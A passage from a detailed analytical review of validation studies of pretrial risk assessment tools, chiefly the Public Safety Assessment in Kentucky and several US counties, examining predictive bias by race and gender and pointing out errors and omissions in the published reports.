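The companion study by Skeem, John Monahan and Lowenkamp, also from 2016, compared how the PCRA performed for men and women in a sample of 14,310 people and found a much clearer intercept difference. According to Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, the PCRA, which does not include gender as a factor, predicted arrest strongly for both men and women, and gender did not change the slope. But at the same score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one. A "moderate" risk rating meant a 37 percent chance of a new arrest for a woman and 52 percent for a man.

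A common regression line therefore overstates women's risk, and leaving gender out of the scale doesn't prevent this. Skeem and her colleagues had expected little gender bias, but they recommended interpreting the scores differently for men and women. That removes the error, but a man and a woman with identical records then get different risk estimates.

DeMichele and colleagues describe a third study in the series, on age, which found that the PCRA overestimated arrests among older people and underestimated them among younger people. The PCRA already awards points for youth, so including a characteristic in an instrument does not guarantee that the same score indicates the same risk in groups that differ on it.

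All three studies followed convicted people under federal supervision for a year or more. Skeem and Lowenkamp warn that the results may not generalise beyond the federal system. DeMichele and colleagues then applied the same four models to the PSA in Kentucky, where the outcomes were missed court dates and arrests over a few months before trial.

### From an audit to a policy

Researchers draw practical conclusions from these tests. In *Testing Predictive Biases at the Intersection of Race-Ethnicity and Sex*, a study of the PSA in three counties, DeMichele, Silver and colleagues stated in advance that finding no significant differential prediction "would support the tools as equitable across race-sex groups". The implicit argument is that the audit found no differential prediction, so the court may use the score on everyone who comes before it. The conclusion follows only with five further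 premises.

1. The test could have detected a difference large enough to matter. Shrink courts A and B to 100 people each and keep the failure rates the same. One group's odds of failing are still double the other's, but the likelihood-ratio statistic for the intercept falls from about 40 to about 4. At the p < 0.001 threshold, the audit would report no differential prediction. In Kentucky only 44 women with the violence flag had a new violent arrest, against 281 men, and DeMichele and colleagues caution against making much of comparisons that rest on so few cases.

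2. The records measure the behaviour the court cares about. Suppose police arrest half of the people who reoffend in one group and a quarter of those in the other. A score at which 10 percent of each group is arrested then corresponds to 20 percent reoffending in the first group and 40 percent in the second, and the regression test would report perfect agreement. Skeem and Lowenkamp took this seriously enough to base their main conclusions on violent arrests, where they argue that police have less discretion, and they cite victim surveys whose racial pattern matches the arrest data for robbery. Missed court dates have no comparable outside check in their study, which did not cover them.

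3. Released people stand in for all defendants. Kentucky held 31.5 percent of people until their cases ended, and DeMichele, Silver and colleagues likewise left out anyone detained throughout, because such a person never had the chance to miss court or be arrested. Judges use what they see in the courtroom as well as the score. If they detain the riskiest people with a given score more consistently in one group than in the other, the released members of the two groups may fail at equal rates even though the groups as a whole would not.

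4. The result holds later and in other places. Cleary declined to draw general conclusions from three colleges, and one of her three already differed from the other two. In 2016 Aguinis and others compared Black and white students in 247 samples, drawn from a set of 176 colleges and universities. The degree of differential prediction varied from one sample to another, even after they allowed for sample size and other statistical artefacts. The colleges used the same SAT. A single scale used in many courts could vary in the same way.

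5. Fairness requires equal meaning of scores, and nothing more. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) argues that a scale without predictive bias can still have a disparate impact, meaning that decisions based on it fall more heavily on one group, depending on how and where a court uses it. On the PCRA, Black people in the matched sample averaged 7.37 points and white people 6.23, so any fixed cut-off for stricter supervision would catch more Black people even if every score meant the same. Skeem and Lowenkamp treat whether that is acceptable as a moral question that the regression cannot settle, and they note that it depends partly on what the scale replaces.

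## The Kentucky re-validation

When DeMichele and colleagues wrote their 2018 working paper, dozens of courts were using the PSA and, by their account, no outside team had yet validated it. They expected it to predict equally well across race and gender. It nearly did for men and women, but its predictions differed between Black and white defendants on all three outcomes. Relative to white defendants, low scores for missing court and the violence scores understated Black defendants' risk, while the new-arrest scores slightly overstated it.

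### A statewide system with the scale already in use

Kentucky is one of four states that have banned commercial bail bonds. Because of its ban, passed in 1976, it is also one of the few states with a statewide pretrial agency. The agency used the Vera Institute's scale from 1976 and a Kentucky scale from 2006, which required an interview and counted housing and employment. In 2011, the state's House Bill 463 made a validated risk assessment mandatory. In July 2013, Kentucky became the first jurisdiction to use the PSA.

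The Arnold Foundation, the PSA's sponsor, supplied a file of 286,247 Kentucky cases. Luminosity, the research firm behind the PSA's development, had already matched each case to a criminal record and worked out which risk factors applied. DeMichele and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RTI International, added up the points and ran the analysis. They would have had no way to notice if Luminosity had matched someone to the wrong record.

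They dropped 45,299 cases booked after 2014 and 679 in which the defendant was under 18. That should leave 240,269 cases, but they report 240,219, and their counts of released and detained cases add up to 240,259. These discrepancies are too small to affect the results, but other errors in the paper do matter.

A case counted as released if the person left jail before the case ended, whether on the same day or two months later. The study includes 164,597 released cases, booked from July 1, 2013 to December 30, 2014. The other 75,662 people stayed in jail, and the study has no outcomes for them. Of the released cases, 81 percent involved white defendants, 31 percent involved women and 17 percent involved Black defendants, though Black people make up only about 8 percent of Kentucky's population. The racial comparison leaves out 3,424 defendants recorded as neither Black nor white.

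Each observation is a case, so a person arrested three times in those 18 months can appear three times. The published confidence intervals were calculated as if every case involved a different person, which makes the differences look somewhat more certain than they are. The researchers counted a difference as significant only at p < 0.001.

Judges had the scores while these cases were open. If they ordered closer supervision for people with high scores, and the supervision worked, the failure rates at high scores are lower than they would have been without it. The study can't separate the effect of supervision from people's underlying risk.

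### Failure rates by score

| Score | Missed court | New arrest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| 3 | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 15.1% |
| 5 | 26.5% | 19.7% |
| 6 | 32.1% | 26.3% |
| All released cases | 14.8% | 10.6% |

Risk rises at every step on both scales, in line with their overall AUCs of about 0.65. But few people have the top scores. About 3 percent of cases had an FTA score of 6, while 44 percent had a 1 or a 2, and those low-scoring cases accounted for more than a quarter of all missed court dates.

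Most of the FTA scale's predictive power comes from one factor, the number of missed court dates in the past two years. That factor alone has a correlation of 0.172 with missing court again, and the whole scale reaches only 0.188. On the NCA scale, being 22 or younger adds 2 of a possible 13 points, yet its correlation with a new arrest was 0.000. The item could still be useful because young people have had less time to build up a record. Youth may raise risk among people with the same record even if young and older defendants are arrested equally often overall. DeMichele and colleagues did not test this. They report that about 12 percent of both age groups had a new arrest, which can't be right because the overall rate was 10.6 percent.

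Estimates of the base rates also differ between studies. An earlier validation of Kentucky's previous scale, on three months of cases from 2009, found that 8 percent of released people missed court and 7 percent had a new arrest. Megan Stevenson's study found missed-court rates of 10 percent for misdemeanour defendants and 13 percent for felony defendants. DeMichele and colleagues call the 2009 sample similar to theirs, but its rate of missed court dates was little more than half as high. A judge trying to convert a score into a percentage would get a different answer from each study.

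The results for the violence flag differ even more. The Arnold Foundation's *Results from the First Six Months of the Public Safety Assessment* (2014) covered 56,866 people booked and released between July and December 2013, the first third of the re-validation period. Of those with the flag, 8.6 percent had a new violent arrest, 17 times the 0.5 percent rate among the rest. In the re-validation, the corresponding rates were 3.0 and 1.0 percent.

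The extra twelve months can hardly explain this. The foundation flagged 6 percent of its cases, or about 3,400 people, and the 8.6 percent rate among them implies about 290 violent arrests in six months. DeMichele and colleagues count 325 violent arrests among flagged people over the full 18 months. Yet total violent arrests, among flagged and unflagged people together, are fairly consistent, at about 560 in the foundation's six months and 1,826 in the 18. So the two analyses seem to have flagged different people. This may be partly because the PSA's developers were still modifying it, and Stevenson reports changes in mid-2014. The working paper lists the foundation's report among its references but does not discuss the gap.

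### Missed court dates by race

The next table gives the main results for each comparison between groups. The odds ratio, from model 3 of the four-model test, compares the first-named group with the second at the same score. The interaction, from model 4, is the factor by which that ratio changes with each additional point. An asterisk marks p < 0.001.

| Outcome | Groups compared | AUCs | Odds ratio at the same score | Interaction |
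|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court | White, Black | 0.655, 0.612* | 0.915* | 1.125* |
| New arrest | White, Black | 0.647, 0.659 | 1.143* | 0.969 |
| New violent arrest | White, Black | 0.666, 0.631 | 0.636* | 1.121 |
| Missed court | Men, women | 0.642, 0.655 | 0.975 | 0.982 |
| New arrest | Men, women | 0.653, 0.637* | 0.985 | 1.019 |
| New violent arrest | Men, women | 0.654, 0.657 | 1.69* | 0.919 |

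Missing court is the only outcome with a significant slope difference. In total, 17.0 percent of Black defendants and 14.3 percent of white defendants missed court. Black defendants also had higher FTA scores, which explains some of the gap, though less than the paper's text implies. DeMichele and colleagues report an average score of 3.17 for Black defendants and 2.38 for white defendants. Dividing the published number of missed dates at each score by the published rate gives the number of people at that score. The averages calculated from these counts are 3.17 for Black defendants, as published, but 2.85 for white defendants. The difference in average scores is therefore about 0.3, not 0.8.

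The first two columns below are the published failure rates. The last two are the rates that model 4 predicts.

| FTA score | Black, observed | White, observed | Black, model | White, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.4% | 6.7% | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| 2 | 11.8% | 9.3% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 13.8% | 15.7% | 13.8% |
| 4 | 19.7% | 20.0% | 19.9% | 19.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 26.5% | 24.9% | 26.5% |
| 6 | 31.0% | 32.4% | 30.6% | 35.1% |

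The observed gap is significant only at scores of 1 and 2. Black defendants with a 1 missed court about as often as Black defendants with a 2, and more often than white defendants with a 2. If Black defendants had failed at the white rate for their scores, about 4,410 would have missed court, but 4,712 actually did. The actual number was about 320 higher than that estimate at scores of 1 and 2, about 35 higher at a score of 3, and about 50 lower at scores of 4 to 6.

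Model 4 describes this with two straight lines on the log-odds scale. The odds for white defendants, relative to Black defendants with the same score *s*, are 0.604 × 1.125^*s*. The lines cross where this equals 1:

*s* = ln(1/0.604) / ln(1.125) = 0.504 / 0.118 ≈ 4.3

White defendants' odds are about 32 percent lower than Black defendants' at a score of 1 and about 22 percent higher at a score of 6. Model 3 has a single slope, so it averages these opposite gaps into odds 8.5 percent lower for white defendants, which badly understates the gap at the bottom of the scale.

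The predicted rates depend on the model's constant, which the paper prints as 0.07 with an interval from 0.067 to 0.09. Such intervals are symmetric on the log scale, which puts the estimate near 0.078, and the table above uses that value. With 0.078 the model predicts about 4,710 missed dates among Black defendants, almost exactly the observed number. With 0.07 it would predict about 4,310. (The interval for the race term, printed as 0.513 to 0.071, presumably ends at 0.71.)

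DeMichele and colleagues give some importance to the crossing of the lines. They write of "extreme differences in the form of the slopes" and say that the scale slightly overestimates white defendants' failures at high scores. The observed rates support only part of this. At a score of 6, the model predicts a failure rate 4.5 percentage points higher for white defendants, but the observed gap is 1.4 points, which is less than its standard error. The two groups' observed rates differ at the bottom of the scale and are nearly the same at scores of 3 and above. The lines cross because a straight line has to tilt to fit that pattern.

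The different failure rates at each score, mostly at scores of 1 and 2, also explain nearly all of the gap between the AUCs of 0.655 and 0.612. Giving Black defendants the white failure rates, while leaving each person's score unchanged, raises their AUC to about 0.65. How the two groups are spread over the scores explains little of the gap, unlike in the invented example with groups 1 and 2.

The scale can't distinguish among low-scoring defendants because it uses so little information about them. A score of 1 means no points, and a score of 2 means one point. The four FTA factors don't measure whatever makes some people with clean records miss court more often than others, and in Kentucky it was more common among Black defendants. Only about one in eight people with a score of 1 were Black, so the overall rate of 7.5 percent mostly reflects white defendants. A court that relied on that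 rate would expect about 270 missed dates among the roughly 3,560 Black defendants with a score of 1, but there were 406.

DeMichele and colleagues do not identify the cause. They suggest some of the problem may lie in the Kentucky data and call for research into why people miss court. The error runs in an unusual direction, making low-scoring Black defendants look less likely to miss court than they were. These defendants would be more likely to go free without conditions, but also without the reminders or check-ins that might have helped them return. Missing a court date brings a warrant.

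Faddoul and colleagues read the Kentucky results as evidence that the PSA is calibrated across races, except for missed court dates among low-risk Black defendants, and that adding race to the scale would improve its predictions. The improvement would be statistically detectable but tiny. For missed court dates, the regression's pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much a model explains, stays at 0.043 when race is added and when the interaction is added. For new arrests, it rises from 0.040 to 0.041. Calibration also has more than one exception, as the arrest scores show.

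### New arrests and violent arrests by race

| Score | New arrest, Black | New arrest, white | Violent arrest, Black | Violent arrest, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4% | 4.0% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 7.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 8.9% | 11.4% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 14.8% | 15.2% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 18.7% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 25.7% | 26.5% | 4.7% | 3.5% |

Black and white defendants had new arrests about equally often (11.1 and 10.7 percent), but Black defendants had higher NCA scores. The published counts imply averages of about 3.2 for Black defendants and 2.8 for white defendants. So white defendants were arrested more often than Black defendants with the same score. This was true at all six scores, and the difference was significant at 2 and 3. Controlling for score, white defendants' odds of a new arrest were 14 percent higher, and the slope relating score to arrest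 did not differ significantly by race. Using one arrest rate per NCA score for both groups therefore overstates Black defendants' risk of arrest, by 2 percentage points at a score of 3.

For violent arrests, the gap is reversed. Based on the counts, 1.8 percent of Black defendants and 1.0 percent of white defendants had a violent arrest. At the same violence score, white defendants' odds were 36 percent lower. (The text gives 40 percent, but the odds ratio in the regression table is 0.636.) The gap was statistically significant at scores of 1 to 4, where judges see no flag. Among flagged defendants, about 3.6 percent of Black defendants and 2.8 percent of white defendants had a violent arrest.

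New arrests include violent ones, so if Black defendants with a given record had fewer new arrests overall but more for violence, they must have had fewer for everything else.

DeMichele and colleagues say that conclusions about the flag are difficult because the numbers are small, "as there were 94 black and 229 white defendants". These are the numbers of violent arrests. About 2,600 black and 8,100 white defendants were flagged. The same mistake appears in the working paper's figures of 44 women and 281 men. The caution still holds, because the precision of the estimates depends mainly on the number of arrests.

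That makes the strict significance threshold harder to defend for violence than for the other outcomes. The interaction between race and the violence score was 1.121, with a 99.9 percent interval, chosen to match p < 0.001, from 0.985 to 1.275. Because the interval includes 1, DeMichele and colleagues report no slope difference. A 95 percent interval would run from about 1.04 to 1.21, and the p-value would be about 0.004. They chose the threshold because their sample was large, but it contained only 1,811 violent arrests among Black and white defendants, 490 of them among Black defendants. The same threshold applies to the AUC gap for violence, 0.666 against 0.631, which they call large but, at p = 0.015, not significant. They also warn that logistic regression can be unstable for outcomes this rare.

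The abstract does not reveal either arrest result. It reports that race moderates the FTA scores, "with no significant differences found for new crimes and new violent crimes", which is true of the slopes at the chosen threshold but false of the intercepts. In the discussion, DeMichele and colleagues write that there is some predictive bias on all three outcomes, though they consider intercept differences less worrying than slope differences. How much either kind matters to a judge depends on its size. A 57 percent difference in the odds of a violent arrest at every score could matter more than a slope difference that disappears after a score of 2, although both groups' violent arrest rates are low.

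The Arnold Foundation had called the PSA "racially neutral and gender neutral" in 2014. Its evidence was a Kentucky measure that added the FTA and NCA scores and counted either a missed court date or a new arrest as a failure. Black and white defendants' failure rates were within one percentage point of each other in four of the five risk categories, and were 8 and 11 percent in the lowest. In the separate results, Black defendants missed court more often and had fewer new arrests than white defendants with the same low scores, so combining the two outcomes partly cancels the differences. The differences do not cancel for a court that uses both scores in a release grid, because a missed date and a new arrest call for different conditions.

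### Men and women

Men and women missed court at the same overall rate, 14.8 percent, and their rates were nearly the same at each score. The largest gap was at a score of 6, where 34.4 percent of women and 31.1 percent of men missed court, but it was not significant. Neither the intercepts nor the slopes differed by gender.

New arrests were more common among men than women (11.1 percent against 9.7), and men had 17 percent higher odds of a new arrest before taking the score into account. At the same score there was essentially no difference (an odds ratio of 0.985), so men's longer records explain the gap. The NCA score ranked men by risk slightly more accurately than women, with AUCs of 0.653 and 0.637, and this was the only significant AUC gap by gender. The NCA score therefore showed differential validity by gender without differential prediction.

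Violent arrests were the exception. Men's rate was about twice women's (1.3 and 0.7 percent), and the score explained only some of the gap, since men's odds were still 69 percent higher than women's at the same violence score. At a score of 3, for instance, 1.5 percent of men and 0.7 percent of women had a violent arrest. Men's and women's slopes didn't differ significantly, and their AUCs were almost identical.

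Skeem, Monahan and Lowenkamp found the same kind of gap in the federal PCRA and recommended interpreting its scores differently for men and women. DeMichele and colleagues disagree with that recommendation. They argue that officials would be making informal adjustments to a tool meant to replace informal judgment, and they wonder whether adjustments for race, age and class would follow. They would rather have developers improve the models. But a better model could close the gap only by including gender, which the PSA's developers deliberately left out, or a proxy for it. Developers, instead of judges, would then have to decide whether to treat men and women differently.

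### How the conclusions changed in print

DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues (2020) published the peer-reviewed version, *Public safety assessment: Predictive utility and differential prediction by race in Kentucky*, two years later in *Criminology & Public Policy*. Five of the working paper's six authors signed it, and the title no longer mentions gender. They use the same 164,597 cases and again report that race moderates the FTA scores. In the abstract, they add that "these differences do not lead to disparate impact" and that risk assessments "are not inherently biased". The Arnold Foundation funded the work, as disclosed in the article.

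The working paper was more critical of the FTA model, describing "serious shortcomings" in how it predicts missed court dates by race. It also contains no test of disparate impact, since it doesn't compare how often courts released Black and white defendants or how many of each group a cut-off would flag. Its tables suggest that a cut-off would affect the two groups unevenly. Based on the published counts, about 16 percent of Black defendants and 10 percent of white defendants had an NCA score of 5 or 6, although the two groups had new arrests about equally often. The 2018 results therefore don't support the added claim, and anyone relying on it would need the article's own evidence on release decisions.

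The other half of the analysis became two further articles. *Bias testing of the public safety assessment* (DeMichele and Baumgartner, 2021) used the same cases to compare Black and white defendants on five kinds of prediction error. *No evidence of bias by sex when testing the public safety assessment* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) returned to the comparison of men and women. Men and women miss court at equal rates in Kentucky, which is unusual, so the article could also compare error rates, and it found them equal on all five measures. It reports no evidence of bias for any arrest or for missing court, which agrees with the 2018 tables. Its abstract does not mention violent arrests, the only outcome for which the working paper had found a difference by gender.

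DeMichele, Silver and Labrecque also omit the finding about race when they summarise the 2020 article in *Smart decarceration*. They cite it as showing a lack of evidence of bias in "calibration (i.e., equality of slopes)". But the slopes for missed court dates were unequal, and the article's abstract reports that race moderated those scores. Equal slopes would not have established calibration either. The violence scores met the paper's standard for equal slopes, yet Black defendants still had 57 percent higher odds of a violent arrest than white defendants with the same score.

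## Results by race and gender in other jurisdictions

In Kentucky, Black defendants with low FTA scores missed more court dates, and at the same violence score, Black defendants and men had more violent arrests. Researchers have since repeated the test in several counties, with far smaller samples. The gap in missed court dates appeared again in Fulton County, Georgia, and Lucas County, Ohio, but not in Pierce County, Washington. Both gaps in violent arrests were in the same direction as in Kentucky in all three counties that RTI, the institute behind the Kentucky study, examined with the same four models.

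### RTI's three county studies

The largest of RTI's three studies is *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment for Fulton County, Georgia* (DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues, 2023), which covered 20,209 people whom the county jail booked in 2017 and 2018 and released before their cases ended. The team also wrote *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment for Pierce County, Washington* (2023) and *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment for Thurston County, Washington* (2023), which covered the same booking years. Arnold Ventures supported all three studies.

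Judges in these counties didn't have PSA scores at the time. RTI calculated the scores afterwards from jail, court and criminal history records, so judges' reactions to the scores can't have changed the outcomes, as they may have in Kentucky. The Pierce study counts each person once, at their first booking. It covers only felony cases because the county planned to use the PSA only for those.

| Place and booking years | Released people | Missed court | New arrest | Violent arrest | AUCs, in the same order |
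|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2013–14 | 164,597 cases | 14.8% | 10.6% | 1.1% | 0.65, 0.65, 0.66 |
| Fulton, 2017–18 | 20,209 | 16.4% | 24.5% | 7.4% | 0.62, 0.65, 0.65 |
| Pierce, 2017–18 | 4,111 | 32.5% | 29.3% | 8.3% | 0.56, 0.61, 0.66 |
| Thurston, 2017–18 | 3,066 | 24.5% | 16.5% | 4.2% | 0.67, 0.68, 0.64 |
| Lucas, 2012–18 | 83% of 48,347 bookings | 27% | 17% | 5% | fair, good, fair |

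The AUCs are mostly close to Kentucky's, but the base rates differ more. Violent arrests were nearly seven times as common in Fulton as in Kentucky. Some of this difference may come from definitions, since Fulton staff wrote their own list of violent offences, which includes simple assault, simple battery and stalking.

The FTA scale in Pierce had the weakest results in the table. At a score of 1, 23 percent of people missed court, compared with 7.5 percent in Kentucky. The rate rose to 36 percent at a score of 3, fell to 31 percent at 4, and reached 44 percent at 6. County officials told the researchers that the courts required many appearances in those years, which gave people more chances to miss one, but have since cut the number. DeMichele and colleagues recommend checking the FTA scale again if the county adopts the PSA.

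These reports compare white people with "people of color", meaning everyone else, and the make-up of that second group varies widely. It is about 98 percent Black in Fulton, 66 percent in Pierce (914 of 1,387) and 36 percent in Thurston (287 of 804), so only the Fulton comparison is close to Kentucky's. The Thurston group also includes 204 Hispanic people, 225 Asian or Pacific Islander people and 88 people whose race the jail recorded as unknown.

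The next table shows model 3's odds ratios between groups with the same score. An asterisk marks a difference significant at the 0.001 level.

| Outcome | Groups compared | Kentucky | Fulton | Pierce | Thurston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court | White, others | 0.92* | 0.94 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| New arrest | White, others | 1.14* | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.82 |
| Violent arrest | White, others | 0.64* | 0.67* | 0.94 | 0.77 |
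| Missed court | Men, women | 0.98 | 1.25* | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| New arrest | Men, women | 0.99 | 1.27* | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Violent arrest | Men, women | 1.69* | 1.27* | 1.23 | 1.20 |

"Others" means Black defendants in Kentucky and people of color in the three counties. The gender rows for Pierce and Thurston correct a labelling error. The variable is labelled "Female" in the published regressions, but its odds ratios match the men's failure rates in the same reports, so it must have been coded the other way round.

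### Fulton County

The racial gap in violent arrests in Fulton was almost the same as in Kentucky. At the same violence score, white people's odds of a violent arrest were 33 percent lower than those of people of color, compared with 36 percent lower in Kentucky. The model implies violent arrest rates of about 7 percent for people of color and 5 percent for white people at a violence score of 2, and about 17 and 12 percent at a score of 4.

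By Cleary's rule, a significant intercept difference is predictive bias whether or not the slopes differ. DeMichele and colleagues don't count this difference as bias. They look mainly at the slopes, and the interaction for violence (1.166, p = 0.051) was not significant at their threshold. They also describe the two groups' predicted rates as nearly identical at scores of 1 to 5. At a score of 1, however, the predictions are 4.8 and 2.8 percent, a difference that is hard to see on a graph whose axis runs to 80 percent. A judge relying on one rate per score would somewhat overestimate the violence risk of white people. The rate would be nearly right for people of color, who make up 84 percent of the sample and so largely determine it.

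For new arrests, the slopes differed significantly by race. In the model, white people's odds of a new arrest are 23 percent lower than those of people of color at a score of 1 and 60 percent higher at a score of 6, and the lines cross just below a score of 3. DeMichele and colleagues misread this as the scale overpredicting new arrests for white people by about 16 percent. That figure comes from the interaction, an odds ratio of 1.158, which doesn't measure the size of any error. A single rate for both groups at each score would overpredict white people's arrests only at low scores, where they had fewer than people of color, and would underpredict them at high scores if the model is right.

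The model is probably inaccurate at the top of the scale. Only about 26 white people had a score of 6, 13 of whom had a new arrest, and the researchers report that the observed rates at scores of 5 and 6 were about the same in both groups. Most white people in the sample had scores of 1 to 3, so those scores largely determine the slope of their line, which predicts too high a rate at the top. Kentucky's FTA line for white defendants was also too high there.

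The clearest error in Fulton is in predicting new arrests for women. Among women with NCA scores of 1, 2 and 3, 11 percent, 17 percent and 25 percent had a new arrest, compared with 15 percent, 22 percent and 31 percent of men with the same scores. Above a score of 3, the rates did not differ. Using the same rate for men and women at each score would therefore overstate the risk of low-scoring women, who have the best case for release without conditions. DeMichele and colleagues report this overprediction in their discussion, but in the executive summary, the part a county official is most likely to read, they report no evidence that the PSA worsens predictive bias by race or sex.

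### Pierce and Thurston Counties

In the two Washington counties, no difference by race or gender was significant at the 0.001 level, either in the AUCs or in the regressions. RTI said it kept that level because the samples were large, although Kentucky's was about 40 times the size of Pierce's and more than 50 times the size of Thurston's. Several of the estimated differences are not small. In Thurston, white people's odds of a violent arrest were 23 percent lower than other people's at the same score, though the whole county sample included only 129 violent arrests.

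In Thurston's counts, about 30 percent of released people scored 1 or 2 on the FTA scale, and 35 percent did on the NCA scale. In the Thurston executive summary, however, DeMichele and colleagues write that nearly 60 percent of people scored 1 or 2 on the two scales, which is Fulton's figure. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research has since repeated the 60 percent in its online summary of the study.

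### Race and gender together

Comparing all white people with everyone else, or all men with all women, can hide a difference that affects only Black women or only white men. DeMichele, Silver and colleagues therefore split the same data into white, Black and Hispanic men and women. They do not name the counties, but the counts match Fulton, Pierce and Thurston. The sample has 26,336 people, three quarters of them from Fulton. Only Thurston recorded ethnicity, so the 165 Hispanic men and 39 Hispanic women all come from there.

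They report one significant AUC gap in 42 comparisons, on the FTA scale in Fulton, where the AUC was 0.685 for white women and 0.603 for Black men. However, 42 is the number of AUC values in their table, including one left blank, and there are 76 pairs of groups to compare. The blank is for the 61 Black women in Thurston, none of whom had a violent arrest. Some of the other values are also based on very few events. The NCA scale seems to rank the same 61 women very well, with an AUC of 0.826, but only about nine of them had a new arrest.

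The FTA scale's AUC for white women in Pierce deserves more attention than it got. It was exactly 0.500, so the score predicted missed court dates no better than chance for these 818 women, a third of whom missed court. The difference from other groups did not pass the 0.001 threshold, so the value appears in the text only as a "poor" exception to AUCs that were otherwise fair to good.

The paper reports an overall AUC of 0.620 for violent arrests in Fulton. This is probably a mistake, because it is lower than the AUCs for all four groups and the 0.65 in the county report.

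In the regressions, one of 32 interaction terms was significant, the one for the slope of the NCA score among Black men in Fulton. Compared with white men with the same score, Black men had about 52 percent higher odds of a new arrest at a score of 1, equal odds at 3, and about 44 percent lower odds at 6. The score therefore separates high-risk from low-risk people less sharply among Black men than among white men. In their discussion, the researchers summarize this as Black men being "under predicted", which is true only at low scores. The county report on the same people had described the result as overprediction for white people.

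Before running the tests, DeMichele, Silver and colleagues wrote that significant differences "would call into question the use of the tools". They found an AUC gap and an interaction but concluded that the results support the PSA. They could reasonably argue that two findings are few among so many tests, but luck is a poor explanation for the interaction. If all 32 true interactions were zero and the tests were independent, the chance of any passing the 0.001 threshold would be about 3 percent. The more persuasive defence is that the interaction did not recur in Pierce or Thurston, where the corresponding odds ratios were 1.02 and 1.05, compared with 0.82 in Fulton.

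### Harris, Kane and McLean Counties

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School used a wider set of tests in Texas and Illinois. *Validation of the PSA in McLean County, IL* (Greiner, Stubenberg and Halen, 2020) tests whether failure rises with the score (overall validity), whether each step up means a similar rise in risk (uniform validity), and whether both hold equally for different groups (equitable validity).

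McLean County, in central Illinois, began using the PSA in January 2016. The sample is 6,345 released cases from then until January 2020, involving 4,707 people. People missed court in 18.1 percent of cases, were arrested again in 15.5 percent, and were arrested for a new violent offense in 5.5 percent. The arrest data come only from county records because the state police had not yet approved the researchers' request for statewide data.

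On the NCA scale, the rate of new arrests rose from 4 percent at a score of 1 to 30 percent at a score of 6, in steps of about 5 percentage points. On the FTA scale, the rate of missed court appearances rose from 9 to 52 percent in steps of 3 to 13 points, and the increases from 1 to 2 and from 5 to 6 were not significant. Having missed court in the past two years correlated more strongly with missing it again than the full FTA score did, so the other three factors seem to have added noise in McLean.

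Greiner and colleagues call the group comparisons inconclusive, and their racial figures are also inconsistent. The text gives 2,662 Black and 3,309 white cases, but the table of failure rates gives 3,036 and 3,324. The table's counts add up to more than the whole sample, even though 6 percent of cases involved people of other races. Greiner and colleagues also describe every racial gap in the table as significant. The gap in missed court dates (19.4 percent of Black and 14.7 percent of white defendants) clearly is, but the gap in new arrests (15.6 against 14.5 percent) is not significant with samples of that size.

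Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research summarises the lab's results for the other two counties. The Kane County, Illinois, study covered more than 13,000 cases from February 2016 to October 2019. The instrument's accuracy was good for missed court dates and fair for both kinds of arrest. Accuracy differed modestly but significantly between Black and white defendants and between men and women on all three scales. Some measures favoured Black defendants and others white defendants, and the results for men and women were similarly mixed. The lab concluded that it had no evidence of unequal validity but could not confirm equal validity.

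Contradictions like this can arise because the AUC uses every score, while balanced accuracy, the lab's second main measure, depends on a cut-off. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures who score above the cut-off and the share of successes who score below it. If a scale separates failures from successes well near the cut-off in one group and at other scores in another, the first group can have the higher balanced accuracy and the second the higher AUC.

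The sample from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, covered more than 60,000 cases from July 2017 to December 2019. The NCA scale did best, with a "good" AUC, and the other two had fair AUCs. Violent arrests followed 10.2 percent of releases with the flag and 3.6 percent without it, a ratio of about three, as in Kentucky and McLean. According to APPR's summary, both arrest scales predicted equally well across race and gender. For missed court dates, the lab found differences between Black and white defendants, but judged them either too small to matter or inconsistent in direction.

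### Lucas County's two evaluations

Lucas County, Ohio, which includes Toledo, adopted the PSA in January 2015. Luminosity, the firm that later prepared the Kentucky file, evaluated the change in a 2016 report. Based on the early results, Matt Alsdorf, then at the Arnold Foundation, announced in Arnold Ventures' *New Data From Ohio Validates PSA Impact* that the share of defendants released without bail had risen from 14 to almost 28 percent, that pretrial crime had fallen, and that Black and white defendants were released at equal rates.

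The page now opens with a notice that those conclusions "relied upon research results that could not be reproduced". Christopher Lowenkamp, Matthew DeMichele and Lauren Klein Warren had tried and failed to reproduce the published evaluation and some later unpublished analyses, including validations of the scale. The notice gives no reason. The failure in Lucas matters beyond Ohio because the Kentucky researchers could not check Luminosity's file. It doesn't show that the file is wrong, but it is a good reason to re-examine it.

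The replacement study used bookings from 2012 to 2018, about 55 percent of which were of Black people. It isn't fully independent of the PSA's developers, since Lowenkamp co-wrote the 2013 research behind the scale and Arnold Ventures paid for the work. Even so, its results are less favorable to the PSA than those of the first study. The release rate fell from 86 percent before the PSA to 80 percent afterwards, though fewer people were in jail because bookings fell by almost 1,600 a year.

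Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Lucas County* reports that both arrest scales performed equally across race and gender, but the failure-to-appear (FTA) scale did not. At low FTA scores, Black people had higher predicted rates of missing court than white people, and at high scores they had lower rates, the same pattern as in Kentucky. False positives (people who scored high but did not miss court) were more common among Black people, and false negatives (people who scored low but missed court) were more common among women.

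Published accounts conflict on the gender result. In APPR's account, women's rate of missing court rose more slowly with the score than men's. In another summary of the same study, men and women had equal rates at low scores, but women had higher rates at high scores, which would mean women's rate rose faster.

### Bernalillo County and other instruments

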